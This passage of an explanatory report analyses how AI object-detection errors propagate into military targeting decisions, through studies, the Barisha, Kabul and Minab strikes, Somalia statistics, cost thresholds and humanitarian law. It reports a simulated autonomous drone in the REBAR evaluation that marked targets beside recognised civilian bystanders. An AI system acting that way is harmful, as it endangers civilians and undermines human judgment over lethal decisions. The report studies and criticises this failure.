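| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
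| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Even a recall of 95%, which few detectors are likely to reach for people seen from the air, would miss someone in four cases out of ten. Staff who need to know that nobody is near a building can't rely on the detector finding no one.

### When several sources share one mistake

In practice, errors are rarely independent. One awning can hide ten people from the drone at once, and a tracker that fails at one dusty crossroads will probably perform poorly at the next.

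Suppose, for example, that the system detects each person with probability 0.95 in daylight and 0.45 at dusk, and half the flights take place in each. The average is still 0.7. The chance of detecting all ten people rises from 3% to 30%, because detection is so good in daylight. But the chance of detecting nobody also rises, from about 1 in 170,000 to about 1 in 790, and at dusk alone it is about 1 in 400. Similarly, if tracks survive 99% of crossings in clear air and 91% in dust, the average over equal numbers of each is still 95%. After 20 crossings, 82% of the tracks in clear air are intact, against 15% of those in dust. A commander can therefore learn little about a particular evening from an average measured in testing.

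Bad weather affects all the cameras in an area at once. Pentagon data cited by Military Times put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60% overall and below 30% in adverse conditions such as poor visibility. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) models this shared effect by applying the same weather scenario to two detection modules, injecting errors into both, and following the effects into the next stage, which works out where objects are. A model that treated the two modules as independent would underestimate how often they fail together.

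Two drones also tend to make the same mistakes if they run the same detector. Suppose a detector misidentifies a lorry carrying pipes as a launcher in one case out of five. Three independent systems with that error rate would all be wrong in 0.8% of cases. Three feeds that use the same detector and show the lorry from similar angles could all be wrong in nearly 20% of cases. A map with one marker from each feed would look the same in both situations.

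Outdated records cause the same problem even when the imagery contains no error. If a database still lists a former barracks as in use, that entry may appear on the digital map, in the written assessment and in the list of possible targets. Staff who compare the three will find that they agree, because they repeat the same entry. Outdated intelligence of this kind was reportedly used to produce the coordinates for a deadly American strike on a school in Iran in 2026.

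The ICRC recommends that users be able to cross-check a system's output against another source of information. This works best when the second source could not have made the same mistake. A person who has visited the farm, or intercepted messages from a rocket unit somewhere else, would be an independent check on the label "rocket launcher". A second drone running the same software would add much less, though it would still help if it flew low enough for an analyst to see the pipes.

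### A gun turret aimed by a detector

Few studies have followed a detector's error into the equipment that acts on it. *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input* (Karlson, Ban and colleagues, 2024), a study sponsored by the US Army, did so for a simulated gun turret. The detector, a Faster R-CNN, was trained on 760 colour images of a small drone. The team ran it on the same images and obtained 955 detections. For each detection, the simulated turret swung towards the centre of the detector's box and fired half a second after it should have reached the aimpoint. For the main error analysis, the team assumed every target was stationary and 1,000 metres away.

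They defined "AI error" as the distance between the centres of the detected box and the true box, measured in mils, a unit of angle. One mil corresponds to about a metre at 1,000 metres. The AI error averaged 0.22 mils, or roughly 22 centimetres at that range, but it varied widely and reached 14 mils in the worst case. The turret's own error, the distance between the point it aimed for and the point it reached, varied 12 to 18 times less, so almost all the variation in the total error came from the detector. The average errors were closer, though, and when the turret started from the corner of the image, its own error averaged 0.25 mils, slightly more than the detector's.

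The confidence score was a poor guide to the AI error. The correlation between them was −0.29, where −1 would mean that the error fell in a straight line as the score rose and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Among the 712 detections with scores of at least 0.99, the correlation was close to zero. Some detections with scores of 0.8 or more were off by as much as 6 mils. Karlson and colleagues suspect the correlation was weak partly because the data contained few low scores.

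Overlap with the true box predicted the error better, with a correlation of −0.67. But testers can calculate this overlap only when they know where the true box is, so a gunner can't use it.

The team then sorted most of the detections into five sets by overlap and simulated shots at ranges from 500 to 3,000 metres. The table gives the detection scores for each set. AP50 and AP75 are average precision at overlap limits of 0.5 and a stricter 0.75, and the last column gives the average over limits from 0.5 to 0.95.

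| Overlap with true box | Detections | Mean confidence | AP50 | AP75 | AP, averaged over limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.6 | 50 | 0.32 | 40% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 95 | 0.47 | 99% | 0% | 34% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 127 | 0.76 | 100% | 33% | 53% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 248 | 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 224 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 91% |

All the measures rose along with the chance of a hit, but AP50 barely distinguished the last four sets, because a box of the right size can be off by a third of its length and still have an overlap of 0.5. For a six-metre truck, that is an error of two metres, and AP50 scores the box the same as a perfect one. The average over several overlap limits separates good boxes from mediocre ones, so a buyer who cares about location should ask for that figure. Beyond 2,000 metres, the chance of a hit fell below 10% for every set, because errors in the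 projectile's flight outweighed those of the detector.

The results have several limitations. The detector was tested on images used to train it, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Sorting the detections by overlap also made measures based on overlap likely to track the chance of a hit. The simulation began with a detection, so missed targets caused no aiming error. It also tested only whether the shot would hit the object in the true box, not whether that object was a legitimate target, so an accurate shot at the farmer's lorry would have counted as a success.

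### Measuring the effect on a mission

Later work comes closer to measuring what users need to know. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025), a study of driving systems, criticises average precision, overlap and F1 for assessing individual frames. It proposes reporting the greatest distance at which a system still detects objects consistently at a given threshold. A drone crew could use a figure like that to decide how high to fly. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call for evaluations that cover effects across linked components, which often come from different organisations. The Maven Smart System, for example, has many suppliers. A supplier that tests only its own detector won't find out what the next program does with a wrong label.

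*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), funded by the US military's research agency DARPA, tested a whole mission in simulation. An autonomous drone searched an area for military equipment such as a mobile radar. It marked a target only after it had a high enough confidence score, observations from several viewpoints and the same label over consecutive frames. The 215 set-ups differed in the drone's approach, how well hidden the target was, how many civilians were present and how close they were.

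The drone did well at detecting objects, telling civilian bystanders from enemy personnel and vehicles, and completing the mission. It did badly at holding back from marking targets near bystanders, even in the easier set-ups. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. A buyer who saw only the detection scores, or even the rate of completed missions, would have missed this failure.

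The drone usually classified bystanders correctly, so a better detector would probably not have solved the problem. The error seems to have arisen later, when the software decided what to do about the people it had found. *REBAR* offers a way to check this by replacing the drone's real detections with perfect or deliberately degraded ones and rerunning the same mission. If the drone still marks targets beside civilians with perfect detections, the fault lies in the decision rules. If the marking gets worse only when the detections do, the developers should start with the detector.

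## What errors have cost in recorded strikes

In the *REBAR* tests, the simulated drone usually recognised bystanders but still marked targets beside them. In real strikes, too, the harmful mistakes have often come after detection, when people decided what a vehicle or building was. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders tend to know more about who died than about what the software displayed.

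### A vehicle in Barisha, 2019

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old labourer named Barakat was riding home from an olive press with two friends. Most of the American surveillance was aimed at the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept and the British airstrike monitor Airwars, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle the human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack, and helicopters hit the friends' vehicle. The attack killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, blew off his right arm and partly disabled his left hand.

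The software correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed. In a test of the detector, this would have counted as a success, because it raises recall without adding a false positive. But a box labelled "vehicle" doesn't show who is inside or where they are going. Someone inferred that this vehicle was a threat to the raid, and it is much less clear what anyone checked before the order to attack.

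The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Manson's book first made Maven's role public in 2026, and Shabibi's account relies on the book. If the book is right, the software contributed to the deaths, since the vehicle might otherwise have passed unnoticed. That doesn't mean the software was at fault, because the same detection could have saved American lives if the vehicle had been carrying fighters towards the compound.

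Better recall has a drawback in a situation like this, because somebody has to identify every extra vehicle the software finds, perhaps within seconds. If a detector doubles the number of vehicles on the screen and the same number of people judge them, each vehicle gets half as much attention.

### Eight hours of watching in Kabul, 2021

American observers made a similar mistake in Kabul on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at the city's airport. Intelligence pointed to another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, and the observers used drones to follow a Corolla for about eight hours. They saw the driver stop at several places and people load containers, and inferred that he was preparing a bomb. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers apparently held water.

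The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The misidentification behind it led the Biden administration to build up the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*.

The US Air Force's inspector general reviewed the strike and blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. He did not attribute the error to AI. He also found that the video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, though the child was easy to miss at the time.

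The observers kept following the same white Corolla, but they had applied intelligence about a different one to it. Careful tracking then made matters worse, because each stop seemed to strengthen the case against the driver. A tracker that never switched identities would have followed Ahmadi all day without correcting the original mistake. The farmer's lorry came to be treated as a "launcher" in the same way, over three nights of sightings.

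People under pressure have made even deadlier errors. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. Judging what AI adds to the danger requires knowing how often people make such errors without it, and individual disasters cannot establish that rate.

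### The school at Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Sources differ on the death toll. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and O'Connor reports 156 civilians dead, including 120 children. The Iranian state outlet PressTV gives 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). In late March, Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) reported over 170.

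The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously to reporters.

The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and American intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. Satellite images show that by 2017 new walls and entrances separated the school from the base. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and logged them in a system that was not linked to the main database used for targeting.

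The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting by other outlets, says people reviewed the building several times without correcting that database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The analyst had seen the crucial fact seven years before the strike, but planners who consulted only the database could not have known it.

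The planners inferred from the old entry that the site belonged to the Guard's naval division, which was high on their list. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, but before this attack they did much of that work in several minutes with Maven, the officials told the Los Angeles Times.

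Several checks might have caught the error, including a review by the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command, the headquarters that conducted the strike, shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about this site.

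Commanders could also have ordered target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether they did. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### Who or what was at fault at Minab

According to the officials, some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. This was a form of automation bias, in which staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a detector misread an image of the school.

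Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, and that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to another person familiar with the work. This suggests that the earlier version did not do what some staff had assumed.

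Other sources blame people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, spoke to former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said that officials had failed to recognise changes in satellite images and that analysts had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. A scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in far more information than people can. Reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

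Albergotti's argument is convincing about where the error began, since people wrote the database entry and left it uncorrected. It is weaker on whether AI would have prevented the strike. The image comparison depended on a reviewer first noticing an anomaly, and by Albergotti's account, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to suspect one. Software that automatically compared images of every site might have caught the new walls. It would probably also have flagged harmless building work at many other sites, and someone would have needed time to review the results.

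Albergotti was also writing in March, before officials described how much staff had trusted Maven. The two accounts are compatible, because some people failed to update a record and others, perhaps in a different office, expected software to detect that it was out of date.

The Pentagon's findings could settle part of this dispute, but it has not released them. The investigation began in March, and officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. On 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had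 still not released it.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The attacking force has a duty to verify its targets, whatever software it uses.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Single strikes cannot show whether AI makes such errors more or less common. American strikes in Somalia allow a rough comparison, because Airwars has tracked them since 2007 and Maven's software reached an American base there in December 2017. The counts below are Airwars' figures for the two years on either side of that date, as given in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's investigation. The fourth column is deaths divided by strikes.

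| Period | Alleged US strikes | Civilians killed, at least | Deaths per strike | Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before | 64 | 25 | 0.39 | Roughly 1 in 7 |
| Two years after | 153 | 79 | 0.52 | More than 1 in 5 |

Strikes rose 2.4-fold and civilian deaths rose 3.2-fold. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike.

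The higher share of strikes that harmed civilians could be partly chance. About nine of the 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, compared with about 31 of the 153 (one in five). If the rate had been one in five throughout and the outcomes were independent, a run of 64 strikes would still include nine or fewer harmful ones about 15% of the time.

The rise in strikes is too large to be chance, but it has an obvious explanation other than software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Even without AI, each change would increase the number of strikes, and a lower standard of certainty could also increase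 the share that harmed civilians. The comparison cannot separate these effects from Maven's because the rule changes and Maven began at almost the same time.

Strike counts from later years suggest that the rules affected the number of strikes more than the software did. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* reports 219 strikes in Trump's first term and 51 in Biden's, so strikes fell by more than three-quarters while Maven was spreading through the American forces. In early 2025, Hegseth removed a requirement for White House approval of strikes outside formal war zones. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) reports that American forces then carried out 124 strikes in Somalia that year, nearly double the previous annual record.

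Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports similar findings from a wider study of 884 air operations by the United States and its coalitions in those countries. The investigators linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and to how much civilian harm commanders could accept. They also found that night attacks caused the largest share of civilian casualties. A former Pentagon official explained that suspects are easier to find at home at night, when their families are also more likely to be there. A fair comparison of strikes with and without AI would therefore have to match the time of day as well as the rules.

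It is also unclear how many of the 153 later strikes involved Maven. Operators there soon disconnected an early, unreliable version. If they carried out many strikes without it, the table's second row mixes strikes that used AI with strikes that did not. According to the investigation, it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

The death counts are uncertain too. By February 2020, the US military's Africa Command had admitted to two civilian deaths in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars thought the true number might be up to about 138.

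Airwars' totals depend on which strikes it includes. Its *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely American actions since 2007 killed between 91 and 167 civilians. The table lists at least 104 deaths in four years because it covers a wider set of alleged strikes. A comparison between two periods is valid only if it uses the same set for both.

### The cost of a miss

In all these cases, forces attacked people they should have left alone. A missed detection can also kill a force's own soldiers. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. Radar failed to detect the drone, and the published accounts do not blame image recognition, so the attack is not evidence of how well computer vision performs.

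The soldiers had been sheltering in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9.38, a loudspeaker announced that it was safe to leave, and they took off their helmets and protective gear. About 20 minutes later, the drone came through the roof without setting off an alarm, according to an Army report described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The soldiers had relied on the absence of a warning, as had the staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

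According to the same report, quoted in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, American and allied forces intercepted most of the Iranian attacks. A defence can therefore perform well on average and still fail badly at one place. The missed drone was also one of several possible causes. Survivors and a whistleblower said commanders had ignored warnings about the building's thin fortifications.

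Undercounting an enemy force can spoil a plan without causing an obvious disaster. Suppose a commander wants three tanks for every enemy tank. A detector with 80% recall and no false positives finds 40 of the 50 tanks present, so the commander sends 120. The commander learns that the real ratio is 2.4 to one only when the fighting starts.

Undercounts are hard to prove afterwards. When an unexpected vehicle appears, the detector may have missed it earlier, the imagery may not have shown it, or it may have been somewhere else at the time. In July 2026, for example, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, but O'Connor reports that Iran was still striking American forces in late November. The list may have omitted weapons that already existed, but Iran may also have hidden, moved or built weapons after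 planners compiled it.

False positives and misses both take up analysts' time. At the rate reported for Maven in Ukraine, 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 incorrect detections. Dismissing them would take an analyst more than four hours at 15 seconds each, or nearly 17 hours at a minute each. In the meantime, imagery that the software failed to highlight would go unwatched. Switching off a noisy detector, as the operators in Somalia did, saves those hours, but analysts then miss the real objects that only the software would have found.

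### Does AI reduce civilian harm?

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm. The Somali figures support Shabibi's finding, but they are not good evidence that Maven increased harm, because the rules changed at the same time.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A supporter may mean that AI makes each strike less likely to go wrong, while a critic may be counting everyone who dies. The two are connected as follows:

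civilians harmed = number of strikes × share of strikes that harm civilians × average number harmed in each of those strikes

If AI cut the share of strikes that harm civilians from 2% to 1%, but also let a force carry out 3,000 strikes instead of 1,000, the number of harmful strikes would rise from 20 to 30. More civilians would probably die, even though each strike would be less likely to harm them.

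Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have occasional horrific accidents but, he says, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. He also warns that automation allows more strikes and so could cause deadly errors at scale. Another weakness of the comparison is that road crashes usually leave a record, so researchers can compare the number per mile, whereas a strike on the wrong people may leave only a disputed claim, as in Barisha.

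The speed of planning affects how much checking each target gets. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in an interview excerpted by Democracy Now! that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. In Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. By his figures, and assuming a 40-hour week, the work per target fell from between 52 and 104 hours to 2.4 minutes.

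Sankar was promoting his company's product, and planning time is not the same as checking time. But Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that a target is legitimate. He expects mistakes as a result.

A force could use some of the time AI saves to check targets. Spending an hour on each of 2,000 targets would take 25 people two weeks, and 25 is far fewer people than Sankar described for 2003. Whether AI makes strikes safer therefore depends partly on whether commanders use the saved time to examine targets or to attack more of them.

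Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". Kabul and Minab both fit this description, because in both the first assumption was wrong and the later work built on it. Lewis said that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error. He added that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools with functions that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

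Lewis thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because a force that doesn't assess its strikes cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Africa Command stopped publicly sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, the year its strikes in Somalia reached a record, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

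## Deciding how much error a use can bear

Assessing strikes afterwards can show how often a tool was wrong, but somebody has to decide beforehand how much error is too much. That limit should be set for each use rather than for the model, because a detector that is right about one time in six may be good enough to suggest where an analyst should look but far too unreliable to justify firing.

### A rule based on two costs

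Someone who receives a detection can act on it or leave it alone, and either choice can turn out to be wrong. Let p be the chance that the detection is right, C_FP the cost of acting on a false positive, and C_miss the cost of failing to act on a real object. In this simple version, correct decisions cost nothing. Averaged over many such cases, the costs are:

cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_FP

cost of not acting = p × C_miss

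Acting is the better choice when its average cost is lower. Solving (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_miss for p gives the bar that a detection has to clear:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to express them in money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as other kinds of cost. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of how to make a model's probabilities trustworthy, gives the example of a false positive that costs four times as much as a miss. The probability threshold is then 4/5, or 80%.

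In cueing, a false positive wastes a few seconds of an analyst's time, while a miss may leave a rocket launcher unseen. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a wasted look, the analyst should check any detection with at least a 1/51 (about 2%) chance of being right, even though a detection at that threshold is almost certainly wrong. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had a similar ideal, with people checking whatever the algorithms found.

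For a strike, by contrast, a false detection is worse than a missed one. If a commander judges a wrongful attack to be 50 times worse than a lost opportunity, the threshold for attacking is a 50/51, or about 98%, chance that the detection is right. A detection with a 60% chance of being right is therefore well worth a look but falls far below the threshold for an attack.

The threshold can also differ from one strike to the next. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes setting a separate threshold for each case when the seriousness of an error varies. Suppose a wrongful attack on a particular house would kill ten people instead of one, and the commander counts that as ten times worse. The ratio becomes 500 to 1, and the threshold rises to 99.8%.

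Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines, a mistake he found in the cost table supplied with a set of German loan data. A targeting staff could easily make the same mistake by counting a threat's removal as a benefit of a correct strike and its survival as a cost of a missed one, which counts the same launcher twice. This would double C_miss, lower the bar from 98% to 96%, and nearly double the share of wrongful attacks the staff would accept.

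### When the score is wrong, and when waiting is possible

The rule requires the true probability that a detection is right, and a confidence score may be far from it. The experimental Air Force model described earlier had a confidence of 90% but was right about 25% of the time. Either figure would be high enough to justify a closer look. If the threshold for acting were 80%, though, someone who trusted the score would have acted and been wrong about three times out of four. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) makes the same criticism of fixed cost thresholds, which cannot guarantee an error rate when the model is overconfident.

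The paper also proposes that the system abstain when it is too uncertain, rather than being forced to decide every case. In military use, abstaining usually means looking again. Suppose another pass by the drone would settle what the object is, and the delay is a tenth as bad as a lost opportunity. If a wrong strike is 50 times as bad as a lost opportunity, as assumed above, attacking at once is better than another pass only if (1 − p) × 50 is less than 0.1, so p must exceed 99.8%. Dropping the target without another pass makes sense only if p is below 10%. Between those values, the crew should look again. The 98% bar is therefore too low when a quick, reliable check is available.

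### Ten thousand vehicles, twenty of them hostile

Even a good detector produces mostly false flags when the object it seeks is rare. Suppose a system examines 10,000 vehicles in a region, and 20 of them are hostile. It finds 90% of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

correct flags = 90% of 20 = 18

false flags = 1% of 9,980 ≈ 100

chance that a flag is right = 18 / 118 ≈ 15%

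A supplier could truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 1% if the system flags 1% of harmless vehicles, even though 85% of its flags are wrong. Anyone who sets a limit on false positives has to specify which of these two rates it applies to.

About 15% of the flags are correct, which is well above the threshold for cueing. The analyst checks 118 vehicles instead of 10,000 and finds 18 of the 20 hostile ones. Checking the other 9,882 would find the last two, but if one miss is as bad as 50 wasted looks, finding both justifies only 100 looks. For a strike, correct flags would have to outnumber false ones by 50 to one. The system could then wrongly flag only about one harmless vehicle in 28,000, compared with one in 100 now.

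The table applies the same detector to regions with different numbers of hostile vehicles. Some flag counts are fractions because they are averages.

| Hostile vehicles among 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 200 | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

The detector has the same recall and false-positive rate in every row, but how its flags can be used depends on the number of hostile vehicles. With two, the flags are not even worth checking at the costs assumed above, while with 5,000 they meet the threshold for a strike.

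This matters when a system moves from a test to the field, because testers often use sets of images in which the sought object is common. Elkan gives a formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes. It is easiest to read in odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose half the vehicles in a test were hostile, and detections with a score of 0.9 were right 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1. In the region with 20 hostile vehicles and 9,980 harmless ones, the base-rate odds are 20 to 9,980 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying 9 by 20/9,980 gives new odds of about 0.018 to 1, so a detection with that score is right less than 2% of the time. The formula holds only if hostile vehicles look the same in both places and harmless ones do too. If the terrain or the vehicles also change,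 as they did when Maven's models went from Afghanistan to the Philippines, this correction is not enough.

Often nobody knows the base rate in a war zone, but a staff can still try a range of plausible values. If a flag would justify action only when at least a third of the vehicles in a town were hostile, someone who knows the town can say whether a proportion that high is believable.

### A war at sea and a war in a city

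Officials have argued to Manson that a war at sea can bear more error than a war in a city. She told Hendrix their argument is that a miss at sea hits water rather than the civilians it would hit in a city, and that the United States would probably accept more risk in wartime. In the fuller version she gave Bateman, commanders could treat everything in a section of sea as hostile once a war has begun, because merchant ships and small civilian boats would have had time to leave. An algorithm would then be good enough if it could detect that something was there, even if it couldn't identify the ship or sometimes lost track of it.

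The argument relies on a high base rate of hostile vessels. Suppose 50 enemy vessels are in the area, and the software can recognise a vessel but cannot tell whose it is. If all other ships have left, every vessel it finds is hostile. If one civilian ship remains, a detected vessel is hostile in 50 cases out of 51, or about 98%, which is the strike bar. With five civilian ships the figure is 91%, and with ten it is 83%. The detector's quality hardly matters in this example, because the figure depends almost entirely on how many civilian ships remain.

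The argument also relies on false positives doing little harm, which is true when the system mistakes a wave for a boat. Suppose wasting a weapon and missing a chance to hit an enemy vessel each count as a loss of 1, and a detection has a 70% chance of being an enemy vessel and a 30% chance of being water. Firing has an average loss of 0.3 and holding fire 0.7, so firing is better. But if the chance of water is 29% and there is a 1% chance of a fishing boat, with a loss of 50 for hitting it, the average loss from firing rises to 0.29 + 0.5 = 0.79, and holding fire becomes the better choice.

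The argument therefore depends on how many civilian ships would leave and how fast, but Manson's account of it includes no figures. She also says in Bateman and Manson that a Chinese exercise around Taiwan could conceal an actual invasion, and that the United States would find it very difficult to recognise the moment it began. Merchant crews would hardly know more, so many might still be in the area in the opening days. The airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down in 1988 was also a civilian craft in the middle of a naval confrontation.

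Low traffic doesn't prove that an area is empty. RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* says the war with Iran has crippled maritime commerce, but commerce can stop when ships are stuck in an area as well as when they have left it.

A force's own vessels may also be there, and Manson adds that commanders would want to be very careful of them. She describes a test in which a drone boat under tow accidentally switched to autonomous mode, capsized the towing boat and headed for its captain, who was in the water. The cause was a control failure rather than a detection error, but the incident shows that an area without civilians can still contain people the force must protect.

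A force can reasonably tolerate more error at sea if patrols have recently confirmed that civilian ships are gone and it can locate its own vessels. Declaring the area hostile doesn't establish either condition. In a city, nobody can plausibly claim that everyone has left, and the base rate is closer to 20 vehicles in 10,000.

### What the law requires

The cost rule by itself would permit an attack on someone who is probably a civilian if a commander valued the opportunity highly enough. When the two costs are equal, the threshold for attacking is only 50%. The law of war restricts that choice, whatever costs the commander enters.

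The main limits are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. It requires forces to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the force must treat that person as one. If there is doubt about an object that normally has a civilian use, such as a house or a school, the force must presume it is not in military use.

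The treaty also requires precautions. A talk published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) lists seven parts of this duty, beginning with constant care to spare civilians. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must cancel an attack if the target turns out not to be military. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but states widely accept some of these precautions as customary law.

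The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide by legal experts to the law on cyber warfare, notes that the wording at sea and in the air is "all reasonable precautions" instead of "all feasible" ones, and that the US Navy's legal handbook uses the same phrase. "Reasonable" may allow somewhat more latitude, but a force must still try to avoid killing civilians in an area it has declared hostile. A missile fired from a ship at a city falls under the rules for targets on land.

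The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to argue that a legal presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt could encourage fighters to hide among civilians. Since a 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. The Department of Defense described these judgments as good-faith assessments.

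The change may be smaller than it looks. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discusses an argument that the 2016 edition of the manual had already come close to stating the presumption. It also cites an Army legal handbook according to which the United States did not apply the presumption to objects as a matter of law.

None of these texts sets a percentage, and neither do the phrases used in American policy. Strikes in Somalia once required "near certainty", and some rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty" that a target is military. One officer may understand "near certainty" as 95% and another as 99.9%. Over 1,000 strikes that only just met the standard, the first reading would result in about 50 wrongful attacks and the second in about one.

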